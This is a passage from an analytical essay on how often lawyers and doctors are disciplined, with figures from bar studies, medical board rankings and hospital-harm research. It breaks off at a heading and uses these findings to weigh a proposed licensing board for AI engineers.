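The largest study of who receives discipline, Kyle Rozema's *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market* (2024), matched employment records for 672,000 lawyers in 2012 and 2020 to the public sanctions that state bodies had imposed since 1990. The lawyers came from 36 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*, an ABA Journal article about the study's working paper.

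In the working paper, Rozema found that 4.4% of lawyers had received professional discipline and that half of the disciplined lawyers who kept their licences later reoffended. Sole practitioners made up 30% of the profession but received 56% of the public discipline. The published version uses the same number of lawyers and also concludes that disciplined lawyers differ from the profession as a whole in the firms they work for and the areas of law they practise.

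The 4.4% figure is consistent with the national surveys. At an annual discipline rate of about 0.25%, a lawyer who has practised for twenty years would have roughly a 5% chance of having been disciplined, or somewhat less because some lawyers are disciplined more than once.

Sole practitioners make up 30% of the profession and account for 56% of discipline, so their rate of discipline is almost three times that of other lawyers (56/30 divided by 44/70). If the 56% is a share of disciplined lawyers rather than of sanctions, about 8% of sole practitioners have a record, compared with fewer than 3% of other lawyers. Similarly, 60% of the lawyers Illinois sanctioned in 2024 practised alone.

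Disciplined lawyers often keep practicing, but discipline changes where they work. Rozema found that disciplined lawyers at midsize and large firms were a third more likely to leave than their colleagues. Among those disciplined, junior lawyers and lawyers at firms where nobody else had a record were more likely to leave. Many moved into solo practice, where no colleague oversees them, and many moved into criminal law, family law and other fields where clients know little about the profession. Those who stayed in firms tended to cluster in particular ones, though all but a small share of the largest firms employed at least one disciplined lawyer.

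Rozema thinks firms worry about their reputations and treat a sanction as a sign of what kind of lawyer someone is, though he calls the evidence for this suggestive. If he is right, employers act on discipline more readily than the public does. A firm checks a lawyer's record before hiring, but someone who needs a divorce may never think to look. As a result, some of the lawyers who most need supervision get the least, which is nearly the opposite of what licensing is supposed to do.

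The reoffending rate shows that a sanction often fails to correct the lawyer who receives it, although nobody knows how many more would have reoffended without one. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the Illinois figures, in which only 15% of the lawyers sanctioned in 2024 had been disciplined before. If half of all disciplined lawyers who kept their licences were disciplined again, repeat offenders should make up more than a quarter of each year's cases. Illinois may catch fewer repeat offenders because it disciplines unusually few of its lawyers, or it may count earlier discipline more narrowly than Rozema does.

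A later study supports the view that past discipline predicts future misconduct. Since 2007, Florida has posted disciplinary records on lawyers' official online profiles and removed them after ten years. Rozema (2025), in *Hiding Lawyer Misconduct*, found that lawyers whose records had been hidden were ten times more likely to offend afterwards than lawyers with clean records. Hiding the records didn't cause the offences, which suggests that keeping them online would not have deterred the lawyers, though it would have warned clients. About 35% of Florida's disciplined lawyers never qualified to have their records removed because they had been disbarred first.

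### Race and the California studies

In 2019 the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, published a study of whether it disciplined some racial groups more heavily than others. George Farkas of the University of California, Irvine, examined records up to 2018 for 116,363 lawyers, 95% of those admitted to the bar between 1990 and 2009. Among Black men, 3.2% had been on probation, compared with 0.9% of white men. Another 3.9% had been disbarred or had resigned, compared with 1.0% of white men. According to the State Bar's *State Bar Conducts First of Its Kind Study on Racial Disparities*, the differences were smaller for Latino men and for Black and Latina women, and Asian lawyers had about the same rates as white lawyers.

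Much of the gap comes from differences in how many complaints lawyers receive. Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* reports that 46% of Black lawyers had received at least one complaint, against 32% of white lawyers, and that 12% of Black men had received ten or more, against 4% of white men. Fortney and Zirke's *Addressing Perceived Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Attorney Discipline* describes a simulation the researchers ran in which Black men had as many complaints against them as white men did. The probation rate for Black men fell to 1.4% and their rate of disbarment and resignation to 1.6%, which removed almost four-fifths of the gap between Black and white men on each measure.

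The State Bar concluded that four factors largely explained the disparities: earlier discipline, the number of complaints, the number of investigations and how often the lawyer was represented by counsel. This explanation is statistical and doesn't rule out bias. Clients may complain more readily about a Black lawyer, and officials decide which complaints to investigate, so a study that adjusts for complaints and investigations may hide some of the bias it was meant to detect.

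California banks must report overdrawn trust accounts, so these reports don't depend on anyone's opinion of the lawyer. Among men with more than ten complaints, Black lawyers averaged 6.8 such reports and white lawyers 3.7. Christopher Robertson, a law professor whom the State Bar hired to propose reforms, thought this pointed to systemic causes more than to individual discretion. A lawyer with little spare cash and no bookkeeper is presumably more likely to overdraw an account. But someone still has to decide which overdrafts to pursue, and among overdrafts above $100, lawyers with larger ones were less likely to be disciplined.

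California then changed its procedures so that investigators normally no longer see closed complaints more than five years old that led to no discipline, and lawyers under investigation receive a letter urging them to find counsel. A follow-up study by two researchers at a consultancy covered about 122,000 lawyers from 2018 to 2023 (Charles River Associates, *Calif. bar touts reduction in racial disparity in atty discipline*, 2025). The gaps between Black and white lawyers in probation and disbarment had nearly closed. Latino lawyers were disbarred less often than white lawyers but put on probation slightly more often (State Bar of California, *State Bar study shows recent progress reducing discipline disparities*, 2025).

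It is unclear how much the reforms helped. Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* (2025) reports that between 2018 and 2023 the share of white lawyers with counsel rose from 15% to 23%, but the share of Black lawyers only from 14% to 18%. The overall increase levelled off after the warning letters began. Black and Latino men still had more past complaints than white men, and officials were still more likely to investigate new complaints against them.

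The yearly numbers are also small. California disciplined 243 lawyers in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethnicity and gender discipline analysis included annual discipline report*. About 3% of them, or seven people, were Black, so a few cases could change the rate considerably. The improvement may well be real, but confirming it will take more years of data.

The State Bar also wanted to expunge disciplinary records, other than disbarments, after eight years without further discipline. The California Supreme Court rejected the plan in October 2025 without giving reasons, according to Marshall Dennehey's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Expungement of Attorney Disciplinary Records* (2026). Rozema's Florida results suggest that expungement would not have caused new offences, though clients would have lost a useful warning.

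In the late 1980s, Hispanic lawyers made up 14% of New Mexico's bar but 29% of the lawyers sanctioned. A task force there suspected that the cause was practice setting, since 79% of Hispanic lawyers in private practice worked alone or in firms of five or fewer. A study commissioned by Virginia found no evidence that race, gender or age affected how a case ended, but it did find that the odds of a sanction were lower in practices with more lawyers.

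### Why sole practitioners receive so much of the discipline

Some lawyers go solo after they are punished, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. An Illinois study of 519 lawyers disciplined between 1998 and 2002 recorded where each worked at the time of the misconduct. Fortney and Zirke report that the share who were already solo was far higher than the share of solo practitioners among all the state's lawyers.

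A better explanation is that solos have different clients. Leslie Levin, a law professor whom Fortney and Zirke quote, points out that solos tend to represent individuals in trouble, such as people facing a divorce or a criminal charge. These clients have a lot at stake emotionally, and if their lawyer lets them down, a complaint to the bar may be the only remedy they can afford. A corporation can take its business elsewhere or threaten to sue. On this view, solos may behave no worse than other lawyers but have clients who are more likely to report them.

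Solo practice may also lead to more real misconduct. New Mexico's chief disciplinary counsel told the task force that solo lawyers often took on more work than they could handle, had no mentor and had never learned accounting or office management. Competition also pushed them to take weak cases that were likely to disappoint clients. Illinois regulators added that solo lawyers have few support staff and poor office systems. These problems make missed deadlines and muddled trust accounts more likely, and both are among the offenses boards punish most often.

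The evidence for bias is strongest at the point where officials decide whether to investigate. In California in 2024, they investigated 41% of complaints against sole practitioners but only 17% of those against lawyers in firms of more than 200, according to Davis Vanguard. The rate was 13% for government lawyers, but 36% for lawyers in firms overall and 38% for lawyers employed inside companies, so having an employer doesn't by itself protect lawyers at this stage. Complaints against lawyers in the largest firms and in government may be weaker, perhaps because more of them come from opponents or from people whom government lawyers have prosecuted. Or officials may be reluctant to take on well-resourced lawyers.

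Underfunded disciplinary agencies have a financial reason to pursue lawyers who can't afford much of a defence because, as Levin notes, those cases are easier to win. Los Angeles Times reporters, whose work Fortney and Zirke describe, found that California legislators treated a backlog as a sign of poor performance, which encouraged staff to close cases quickly and avoid complicated ones. Chima Anyanwu, a Black sole practitioner, won $64,000 for sixteen homeless people and paid them what they were owed, but left his own $4,000 fee in the trust account for five weeks too long. He received a thirty-day suspension and two years' probation for this and two other small infractions. Tom Girardi, a famous lawyer who was stealing millions from clients, kept practising despite a long run of complaints.

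California has had a law against this kind of imbalance since 2000. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 6095.1*, forbids the State Bar to bring a disproportionate number of cases against solo practitioners and small firms unless they also draw a similarly high number of complaints. Because of that exception, the State Bar can comply with the law and still bring almost no cases against large firms if their clients rarely complain.

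The remaining explanation for the low discipline rate among lawyers in firms is that their colleagues may prevent misconduct or their firms may keep it private. A partner may spot an error before it reaches the client, or a clerk may keep track of the deadlines. After a breach, the firm can repair the damage, compensate the client and perhaps dismiss the lawyer without telling the bar. Levin adds that lawyers in large firms may be able to hide behind the conduct of others.

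No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. The State Bar's 2019 analysis comes closest. It found that the difference between solos and lawyers in larger firms shrank substantially after adjustment for complaints, legal representation and other factors, but remained statistically significant for probation. That makes the number of complaints the most likely main cause, though bias may also contribute. The analysis doesn't show whether solos attract more complaints because they do worse work or because their clients are more willing to report bad work. The answer matters for AI engineers because few of them work alone.

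## How often doctors are disciplined, and why states differ

AI engineers have more in common with doctors than with the sole practitioners who receive much of the bar's discipline, because most American doctors work for hospitals or health systems. Medical boards also have better sources of information than bar regulators, since hospitals and malpractice insurers must report some of the doctors who get into trouble. Even so, doctors seem to receive heavy sanctions less often than lawyers. The best recent figure for doctors is 0.81 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 licences, while state authorities suspended or disbarred about 1.6 of every 1,000 lawyers in 2018.

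The figure for doctors comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has long ranked medical boards by how often they discipline doctors. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024) counts the more serious sanctions that the country's 64 medical boards imposed over those three years. Public Citizen still featured this edition on its website in July 2026.

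In this ranking, a serious disciplinary action is one that clearly affects a doctor's ability to practise, such as when a board revokes, suspends, restricts or refuses to renew a licence. The category also covers doctors who surrender or limit their licences while under investigation. It excludes probation, because Oshel and Steinbrook consider most of its conditions, such as requiring a chaperone at pelvic examinations, unenforceable. Several sanctions in the same order count as one action.

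By Public Citizen's count, the boards' serious actions fell from 1,289 in 2021 to 1,250 the next year and 1,196 the year after. That averages 0.81 a year for every 1,000 state licences. Many doctors hold licences in several states, so the rate per doctor must be somewhat higher. A study of 2010 to 2014, summarised in Becker's Spine Review's *5 things to know about variation in physician discipline across state lines*, found 1.15 serious actions a year per 1,000 practising doctors.

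Lighter sanctions are more common. The same study found 3.75 actions of all kinds per 1,000 doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' umbrella organisation, counts still more. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports that the Federation counted 7,942 actions in 2015, of which just over 1,200 restricted a doctor's licence. The Federation's *About Physician Discipline* says boards issue orders even for minor administrative problems, such as renewing a licence late.

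In California, complaints are about as common against doctors as against lawyers. Hooper Lundy's *Highlights from the Medical Board of California 2024-2025 Annual Report* reports 9,707 complaints for that fiscal year, or roughly six for every 100 licences. The board sent 1,012 of them for further investigation. In 2023 it took 94 serious actions, so it probably takes about one for every 100 complaints.

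### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Public Citizen's counts come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that has collected reports on doctors and other health workers since September 1990. State boards must report their sanctions to it, and hospitals and insurers must file reports there too. Robert Oshel, the ranking's first author, is a former associate director of the Data Bank.

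Hospitals have to consult the Data Bank before they give a doctor a staff appointment, and again every two years. Medical boards can choose whether to consult it. The public can't look up individual doctors, although researchers can download the data without names. The American Medical Association has opposed opening the records to patients, and in 1993 it called for abolishing the Data Bank.

Some malpractice payments never reach the database. If a hospital settles a claim in its own name, the doctor who made the mistake may go unreported, a gap known as the corporate shield. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians Reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank for Sexual Misconduct, 2003–2013* cites an estimate that this gap causes paid claims to be undercounted by about 20%. Insurers also have to report a payment only if the patient demanded it in writing. Oshel and Steinbrook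 write that some insurers therefore encourage patients not to make written demands.

A board can subscribe to the Data Bank for $2.50 per doctor per year and learn of any new report within 24 hours. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled and another six had fewer than ten. The subscription may well be worth having, but boards that pay for it don't reliably discipline more doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook write that, apart from Wyoming's, the few boards that enrol nearly all their doctors were among the twenty highest-ranked, but their own table puts two of these boards lower, with Massachusetts 38th and Florida's board for osteopathic doctors 28th. (Osteopaths hold a separate medical degree, and thirteen states license them through a separate board.)

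### The gap between Ohio and Indiana

Among boards with at least 5,000 licences, Ohio's had the highest rate in 2021–2023, at 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licences a year. Neighbouring Indiana's had the lowest, at 0.17. Indiana had 32,017 licensed doctors, and its board took about five serious actions a year, compared with the 58 or so it would have taken at Ohio's rate.

| Board | Licences, 2022 | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Rate per 1,000 | Actions a year at Ohio's rate |
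|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 | 97 |
| New York | 107,789 | 110 | 1.02 | 196 |
| California (M.D.) | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 | 283 |
| Massachusetts | 38,566 | 19 | 0.49 | 70 |
| Pennsylvania (M.D.) | 55,824 | 14 | 0.26 | 102 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 | 58 |

If every board had matched Ohio's rate, boards would have taken 2,803 serious actions in 2023, more than twice the actual number. Oshel and Steinbrook know of no evidence that even Kentucky's 2017–2019 rate of 2.29, which was higher than Ohio's, would adequately protect patients.

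### Whether the gap comes from boards or doctors

Oshel and Steinbrook conclude that the differences reflect how boards perform, not how doctors behave. They assume that doctors are about as likely to be incompetent or dishonest in one state as in any other. If so, equally vigilant boards would discipline doctors at roughly equal rates. They say there is no reason to believe otherwise, but there is little direct evidence for the assumption, because no state has a measure of misconduct that is independent of who reports and punishes it.

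Chance can't explain the most extreme differences between states. Indiana took 16 serious actions in three years. At Ohio's rate, it would have taken about 175, and chance would normally change a count of 16 by only about four. Chance matters more for small boards. Wyoming, for example, rose from 37th place to 13th between editions because its yearly average increased from about three actions to about six.

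Differences in doctors' conduct may explain part of the gap. Ohio and Kentucky suffered badly in the opioid epidemic, and their boards may have had more reckless prescribers to punish. But Indiana had a serious opioid problem too. Even if Ohio's doctors misbehaved twice as often as Indiana's, an offender in Ohio would still have been more than five times as likely as one in Indiana to receive a serious sanction.

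Changes within one state are better evidence than differences between states, because most of the doctors stay the same. Indiana's board took 56 serious actions from 2017 to 2019 and 16 from 2021 to 2023, a fall of 71%, while the national total fell by 15%. The pandemic may have reduced complaints and delayed hearings, but it affected every state. Indiana's doctors are unlikely to have improved that much in four years.

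The law can also change the rate quickly. Public Citizen ranked Pennsylvania 45th for 2003. The state's Mcare Act then significantly increased the medical board's actions, according to Claims Journal (2005), and the board's score on the Federation's weighted index of sanctions more than doubled in a year.

Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, found that larger boards, boards with more staff and boards organisationally independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often. Political control of a board's budget made no apparent difference. NBER's *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2009), a summary of the same research, reports that boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981, and that by the mid-1990s the rate had increased eightfold. Worse conduct by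 doctors is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

Public Citizen is therefore probably right that doctors' conduct explains only a small part of the gap between Ohio and Indiana. But Indiana's board members may not be to blame for the rest. Complaints there go to the state attorney general's office, and the board has only limited authority to investigate, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That office may be as responsible for the low rate as the board is. Oshel himself, quoted by The Hospitalist, blames inadequate budgets and boards dominated by doctors, as well as weak enforcement.

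### How records distort the ranking

Pennsylvania's main medical board reported 84 serious actions to the Data Bank for 2017, 30 for 2021, 13 for 2022 and none for 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook call the trend "particularly alarming". They checked with the Data Bank, which confirmed the 2023 figure and listed Pennsylvania's boards as complying with their reporting duties.

The state's own records (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) list 123 revocations, suspensions and surrendered licences for the same board from 2021 to 2023, compared with the 43 serious actions in the Data Bank. In 2023 there were 5 revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 surrendered licences. The board also licenses physician assistants and some other health workers, so some of the 123 sanctions were probably against people who weren't doctors. If all of them had been against doctors, Pennsylvania's rate would have been about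 0.73 instead of 0.26, the same as California's and close to the middle of the ranking.

The Federation's own database has a similar problem because boards report their sanctions to it at varying intervals. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* urges the boards to report more consistently.

A state's rank also depends on which sanctions are counted. John Alexander Harris and colleagues examined 21,647 actions that the Data Bank recorded from 2010 to 2014. The Hospitalist's *State board discipline of physicians varies widely by state* reports that, after they controlled for the supply of doctors, the malpractice climate and year-to-year variation, the rate of all actions still varied fourfold, from two per 1,000 doctors in Massachusetts to eight in Delaware. But Delaware ranked 51st of 54 in Public Citizen's count of serious actions for 2021–2023.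 The two counts cover different years, and Delaware's board takes only one to four serious actions a year. However, Harris's team also found no correlation between states' rates of major and minor actions, so a board that ranks low on serious actions may still issue many reprimands.

Harris was more cautious than Public Citizen about what the gap proves. He told The Hospitalist that it could come from differences in misconduct, reporting or how often boards investigate. In Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, he said that nobody knows the right rate of discipline, but "no state should want to be in the extremes".

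Boards' views of the ranking tend to depend on where they place in it. When Connecticut placed 37th for 2017–2019, the reply was that the ranking did not show the whole picture, although it echoed concerns some board members already had, according to Connecticut Public's *Ranking of Connecticut medical board’s ‘serious disciplinary actions’ echoes members’ concerns* (2021). When Wisconsin placed 8th for 2019–2021, the chair of its board called the ranking "an important measurement" in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients*. Connecticut's reply is fair, since the ranking omits probation and private warnings and depends on what boards report. But a board that wanted to show it was vigilant could give a much better answer by publishing what it did with each kind of complaint.

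Public Citizen could tell that Indiana's rate was low only because it could compare Indiana's board with those of other states. Chinmayi Sharma proposes a single federal board for AI engineers, which would have no similar boards to compare it with. If it disciplined one engineer in 10,000 each year, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether engineers were behaving well or the board was doing too little.

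### Whether discipline has declined

Public Citizen's older reports gave much higher national rates, peaking at 3.72 serious actions per 1,000 doctors in 2004, compared with 0.81 in 2021–2023. But the older reports used a different source and a broader definition of serious discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* describes one report that relied on the Federation's figures and counted probation as serious. The two rates therefore don't show how much of the apparent drop of almost four-fifths is real.

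The rate declined somewhat within each series. In the older one, it was 21.5% below its 2004 peak in 2008 (Claims Journal, 2009) and 18% below that peak in 2009 (Public Citizen, 2010). In the newer one, it fell from 0.92 in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023.

Part of the newer fall is probably an artefact of reporting. About 100 of the serious actions that boards took in 2021 reached the Data Bank too late for Public Citizen's previous edition. The rate of 0.92 now includes those late reports, but the rate of 0.81 uses data from March 2024, before late reports for 2023 had arrived. If 2023 also gains 100 actions, the rate for 2021–2023 will be about 0.83. Pennsylvania's two boards account for another part of the fall. They reported 80 serious actions for 2019 and none for 2023, a drop equal to more than a quarter of the national fall between those years. The state's own count suggests that much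 of this drop came from a change in reporting. There was probably still a modest real decline, but Oshel and Steinbrook can't say how much of it the pandemic caused.

### What doctors are disciplined for

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Saver (2024), *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation*, which examined how often boards punished doctors for false claims about Covid-19 and other medical subjects. To compare this with other offences, Saver's research assistants read the documents in 3,128 cases in which the five most populous states had sanctioned a doctor. The cases ran from January 2020 to May 2023, except in Texas, where complete files ended in March 2022. Many cases had more than one ground for discipline, and the grounds totalled 6,655.

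| Ground for discipline | Times cited | Share of all grounds | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or incompetence | 1,911 | 29% | 61% |
| Other, mostly sanctions copied from another state | 1,102 | 17% | 35% |
| Poor record-keeping | 990 | 15% | 32% |
| Inappropriate prescribing | 901 | 14% | 29% |
| Crime | 599 | 9% | 19% |
| Alcohol or drug abuse | 320 | 5% | 10% |
| Sexual or boundary misconduct with patients | 198 | 3% | 6% |

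Other studies suggest that boards spend less of their effort on clinical competence than these figures imply. *Physician Licensing and Discipline* (Liu and Hyman, 2021) used Indiana's licensing records from 1972 to 2015 and found that the state had disciplined only 1.2% of its doctors. Drug diversion (taking or selling medical drugs for illegitimate use), substance abuse and sexual misconduct made up 60% of the actions. In the Data Bank records that Harris's team studied, negligence was the stated basis for 9% of actions, illegal activity for 8%, substance abuse for 4% and sexual misconduct for 2%.

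Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study classified cases. Saver's assistants recorded every ground they found, so a doctor who prescribed opioids carelessly could count under negligence, prescribing and poor records. The Data Bank uses the category that a board chooses when it files its report, and 38% of Harris's actions had an unspecified basis. Without those, negligence accounts for about 15%. Discipline for substance abuse has also become rarer, which may help explain why it is so prominent in Indiana's older records. *Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* reports a fall from 5.6 such actions per 10,000 doctors in 2004 to 1.6 in 2020.

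The true share for clinical competence could lie anywhere between these figures, and it will vary by state. Saver's numbers deserve the most weight for recent practice in large states because his team read the case files. They still don't show that boards are good at finding incompetence, because a board that receives many allegations of poor care could ignore most of them and still discipline doctors for negligence more often than for anything else. Such allegations were among the most common in the record 3,938 cases that the North Carolina Medical Board opened in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

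A sizeable share of disciplinary actions copy a penalty imposed by another state. The Federation alerts boards within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of their licence holders, and some states then impose a matching penalty automatically. This stops doctors from escaping a suspension by moving, but it also means that one offence can appear several times in the statistics, so boards uncover fewer separate offences than the number of actions suggests.

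Saver's main finding was that boards almost never punished misinformation. Only 6 of the 6,655 grounds for discipline concerned false claims to the public, and 21 concerned false claims to patients. The Federation had warned in 2021 that doctors who spread falsehoods about vaccines could face discipline, and two-thirds of boards had seen an increase in complaints about Covid misinformation. Saver suggests that boards rarely acted because they had no agreed definition of misinformation, free-speech law limited what they could do, and the harm was spread across the public instead of falling on an identifiable patient.

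He also thinks that underfunded boards prefer to pursue offences that are easy to prove, such as those where a court has already convicted the doctor. Simone Gold, the founder of an anti-vaccine group, widely promoted discredited treatments for Covid. California's board made her licence inactive only after she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

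An AI board would face some of the same difficulties, since frontier AI also lacks settled standards and a dangerous model may endanger the public at large. Free speech would be less of an obstacle to punishing someone for skipping a test. But Saver's results suggest that a warning from the profession will have little effect if the board can't define the offence or afford to investigate it.

### Doctors with many malpractice payments

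A small number of doctors account for a large share of paid malpractice claims. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), David Studdert and colleagues used the Data Bank to trace claims paid between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors had at least two paid claims, and they accounted for 32% of all paid claims. A doctor with three paid claims was about three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one.

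Malpractice claims ought to help a medical board find doctors to investigate. Many negligent injuries never lead to a claim, but the board can review the short list of doctors who have accumulated claims. Some boards automatically open an investigation once a doctor has had a certain number of settlements within a set period.

Most doctors with many malpractice payments have never been disciplined by a medical board. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more payments in the Data Bank, a worse record than over 99% of doctors who had practised since 1990. Oshel found that 75% of the 9,837 had never received even a minor sanction from a board.

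Boards can reply that a payment doesn't prove negligence. The Federation points out that insurers sometimes settle without consulting the doctor or deciding who was at fault, and that claims depend on a doctor's specialty, patients, location and years in practice. An obstetrician with thirty years in practice will attract more claims than a dermatologist. A board that disciplined everyone with five payments would punish some good doctors who do high-risk work. But a list of names can justify only opening an investigation, and the objection is weaker against that.

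Liu and Hyman (2019), in *Targeting Bad Doctors*, compared malpractice claims with disciplinary sanctions in Indiana, using 41 years of records on almost 30,000 doctors. Sanctions were much rarer than claims, and only a small number of doctors had both. But doctors with more claims were more likely to be disciplined, and paid claims raised the likelihood more than unpaid ones. Doctors with severe sanctions were also more likely to have a paid claim. Malpractice records therefore help somewhat to identify dangerous doctors, though Indiana's board evidently made little use of them.

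The Data Bank's hospital reports are harder for boards to dismiss, because other doctors have usually assessed the work. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted the privileges (the right to treat patients there) of 17,054 doctors for more than thirty days. Boards had taken action, if only a reprimand, against 51.8% of them. Boards had acted against 54.1% of the 933 doctors whom hospitals had found to be an immediate threat to health or safety, hardly more than for the rest.

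## Misconduct that never produces a complaint

Somebody had noticed the conduct of the doctors in those hospital reports, but breaches that nobody notices or reports never enter a board's records. A low sanction rate could therefore mean that a profession's members behave well or that they are seldom caught.

The steps from a breach to a sanction form a detection chain. Some cases drop out at each step, so the number of sanctions is a product:

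sanctions = breaches × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those upheld and punished

The table applies the formula to three imaginary professions with 100,000 members each. All the figures are invented.

| | Honest members | Hidden breaches | Lenient board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches a year | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 10% | 50% |
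| Breaches reported to the board | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Share of those upheld and punished | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Sanctions a year | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Each hypothetical profession has two sanctions a year per 1,000 members, close to the real rate of public discipline for American lawyers. The profession with honest members and the one with hidden breaches would publish identical statistics, although breaches are twenty times as common in the second. Someone would have to look for breaches directly to tell the two apart. An outsider might instead suspect the lenient board, because it receives five times as many reports as the others and rejects most of them.

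The last share in the formula covers only reports of real breaches, so the 2018 rate of 3.5 lawyers publicly disciplined per 100 complaints is not an estimate of it.

The formula also counts breaches, not people, and repeat offenders give others more chances to notice. Suppose each breach has a 5% chance of ending in a sanction, independently of the others. Someone who commits ten breaches then has about a 40% chance of at least one sanction (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Complaints may therefore stop more repeat offenders than the rate per breach suggests, unless whatever hid the first breach also hides the rest.

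### Negligence in hospital records

Medicine offers the best evidence on the early links, because hospitals keep detailed records that other doctors can review. The best-known example is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Brennan, Leape and colleagues published its main results in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (1991). They analysed 30,121 randomly chosen records of patients treated at 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened every record for signs of trouble and passed about a quarter of them to doctors. Two doctors independently reviewed each of those records.

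The doctors looked for adverse events, injuries caused by treatment rather than disease and that lengthened the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They then judged whether each injury was due to negligence, defined as care below the standard expected of doctors in the community. Adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays, and negligent ones in 1.0%. Scaled up to the whole state, that meant an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries in a year, including 6,895 deaths.

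In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (1991), Localio, Lawthers and Brennan matched the sample to the state's malpractice records to see how many of these injuries led to a legal claim. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the researchers estimated the share at 1.5%, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2%. At that rate, New York's negligent injuries would have produced about 400 claims.

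The state had about 3,570 claims that year, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Localio and colleagues warn that this ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in their sample concerned treatment that the reviewers had not judged negligent. A regulator that relied on claims would have missed nearly all the negligent injuries and spent much of its time on other cases.

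The judgements of negligence were the study's weak point. When a second team reviewed the records from two of the hospitals, it agreed with the original verdicts on negligence 93% of the time, but largely because both teams found none in most cases. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* calls the study "fundamentally flawed", though the company is a malpractice insurer and has an interest in the matter. Even if half of the 280 injuries had not been negligent, and all eight claims had come from the other half, fewer than 6% of the negligently injured patients in the sample would still have claimed.

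Claims are also an imperfect guide to complaints, because a lawsuit usually requires a lawyer willing to take the case, while a complaint to a board costs little. And a board might reasonably decide not to discipline a good doctor for one lapse, so the study doesn't show that 98% of dangerous doctors escaped discipline. But it counted only negligence that injured someone. Brennan and colleagues thought medical records were a poor guide to careless acts that did no harm, and patients have even less reason to know about those.

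Most people who believe they have suffered a medical injury do not complain in writing. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports on 1,116 people in a Norwegian survey who thought they had suffered an adverse event. About 41% had considered complaining, 28% had complained orally and 11% had complained in writing. Some may have been mistaken about the cause of their illness, but that does not explain why so few complained in writing, since they still believed they had been harmed.

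Injured people also differ in how likely they are to complain. *Relationship Between Complaints and Quality of Care in New Zealand* (Bismark, Brennan and Paterson, 2006) found that most medical injuries led to no complaint and that the ones that did tended to be severe. Patients who were elderly, poor or of Pacific ethnicity were less likely to complain. A doctor who treats mainly such patients could therefore have a cleaner record than a colleague in a richer suburb who makes the same mistakes.

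### Harm that hospitals do not record

A more recent review, *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), shows that harm in hospitals remains common. It covered 2,809 admissions to eleven Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records for clues that earlier research had linked to harm, and doctors judged the possible cases. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, at least one preventable event in 6.8%, and a preventable event that caused serious or worse harm in 1.0%.

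The Massachusetts reviewers used a different search method and included events such as falls and bedsores in their count, so hospital care had not necessarily become six times as dangerous since 1984. An event can also be preventable without being negligent, since a hospital may be able to prevent an infection that no individual caused by careless work. The 1.0% figures for Massachusetts and New York therefore measure different things, and their agreement is a coincidence.

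Hospital staff ought to recognise many of the injuries that patients miss. The federal health department's inspector general tested whether hospitals record patient harm, starting from 299 harm events that an earlier review had found among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. Their reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of the 266, and the answers left it unclear whether the systems had captured another 16%.

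Concealment was not the usual explanation. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the captured events to outside authorities, and they reported five, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.)

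Fifteen events are too few for a reliable rate, and many of the injuries involved no misconduct. But a hospital that doesn't record an injury can't find out whether anyone was at fault. Recording seems to have improved since 2012, when, according to TechTarget, the inspector general reported that 86% of events went unrecorded.

### Colleagues who know

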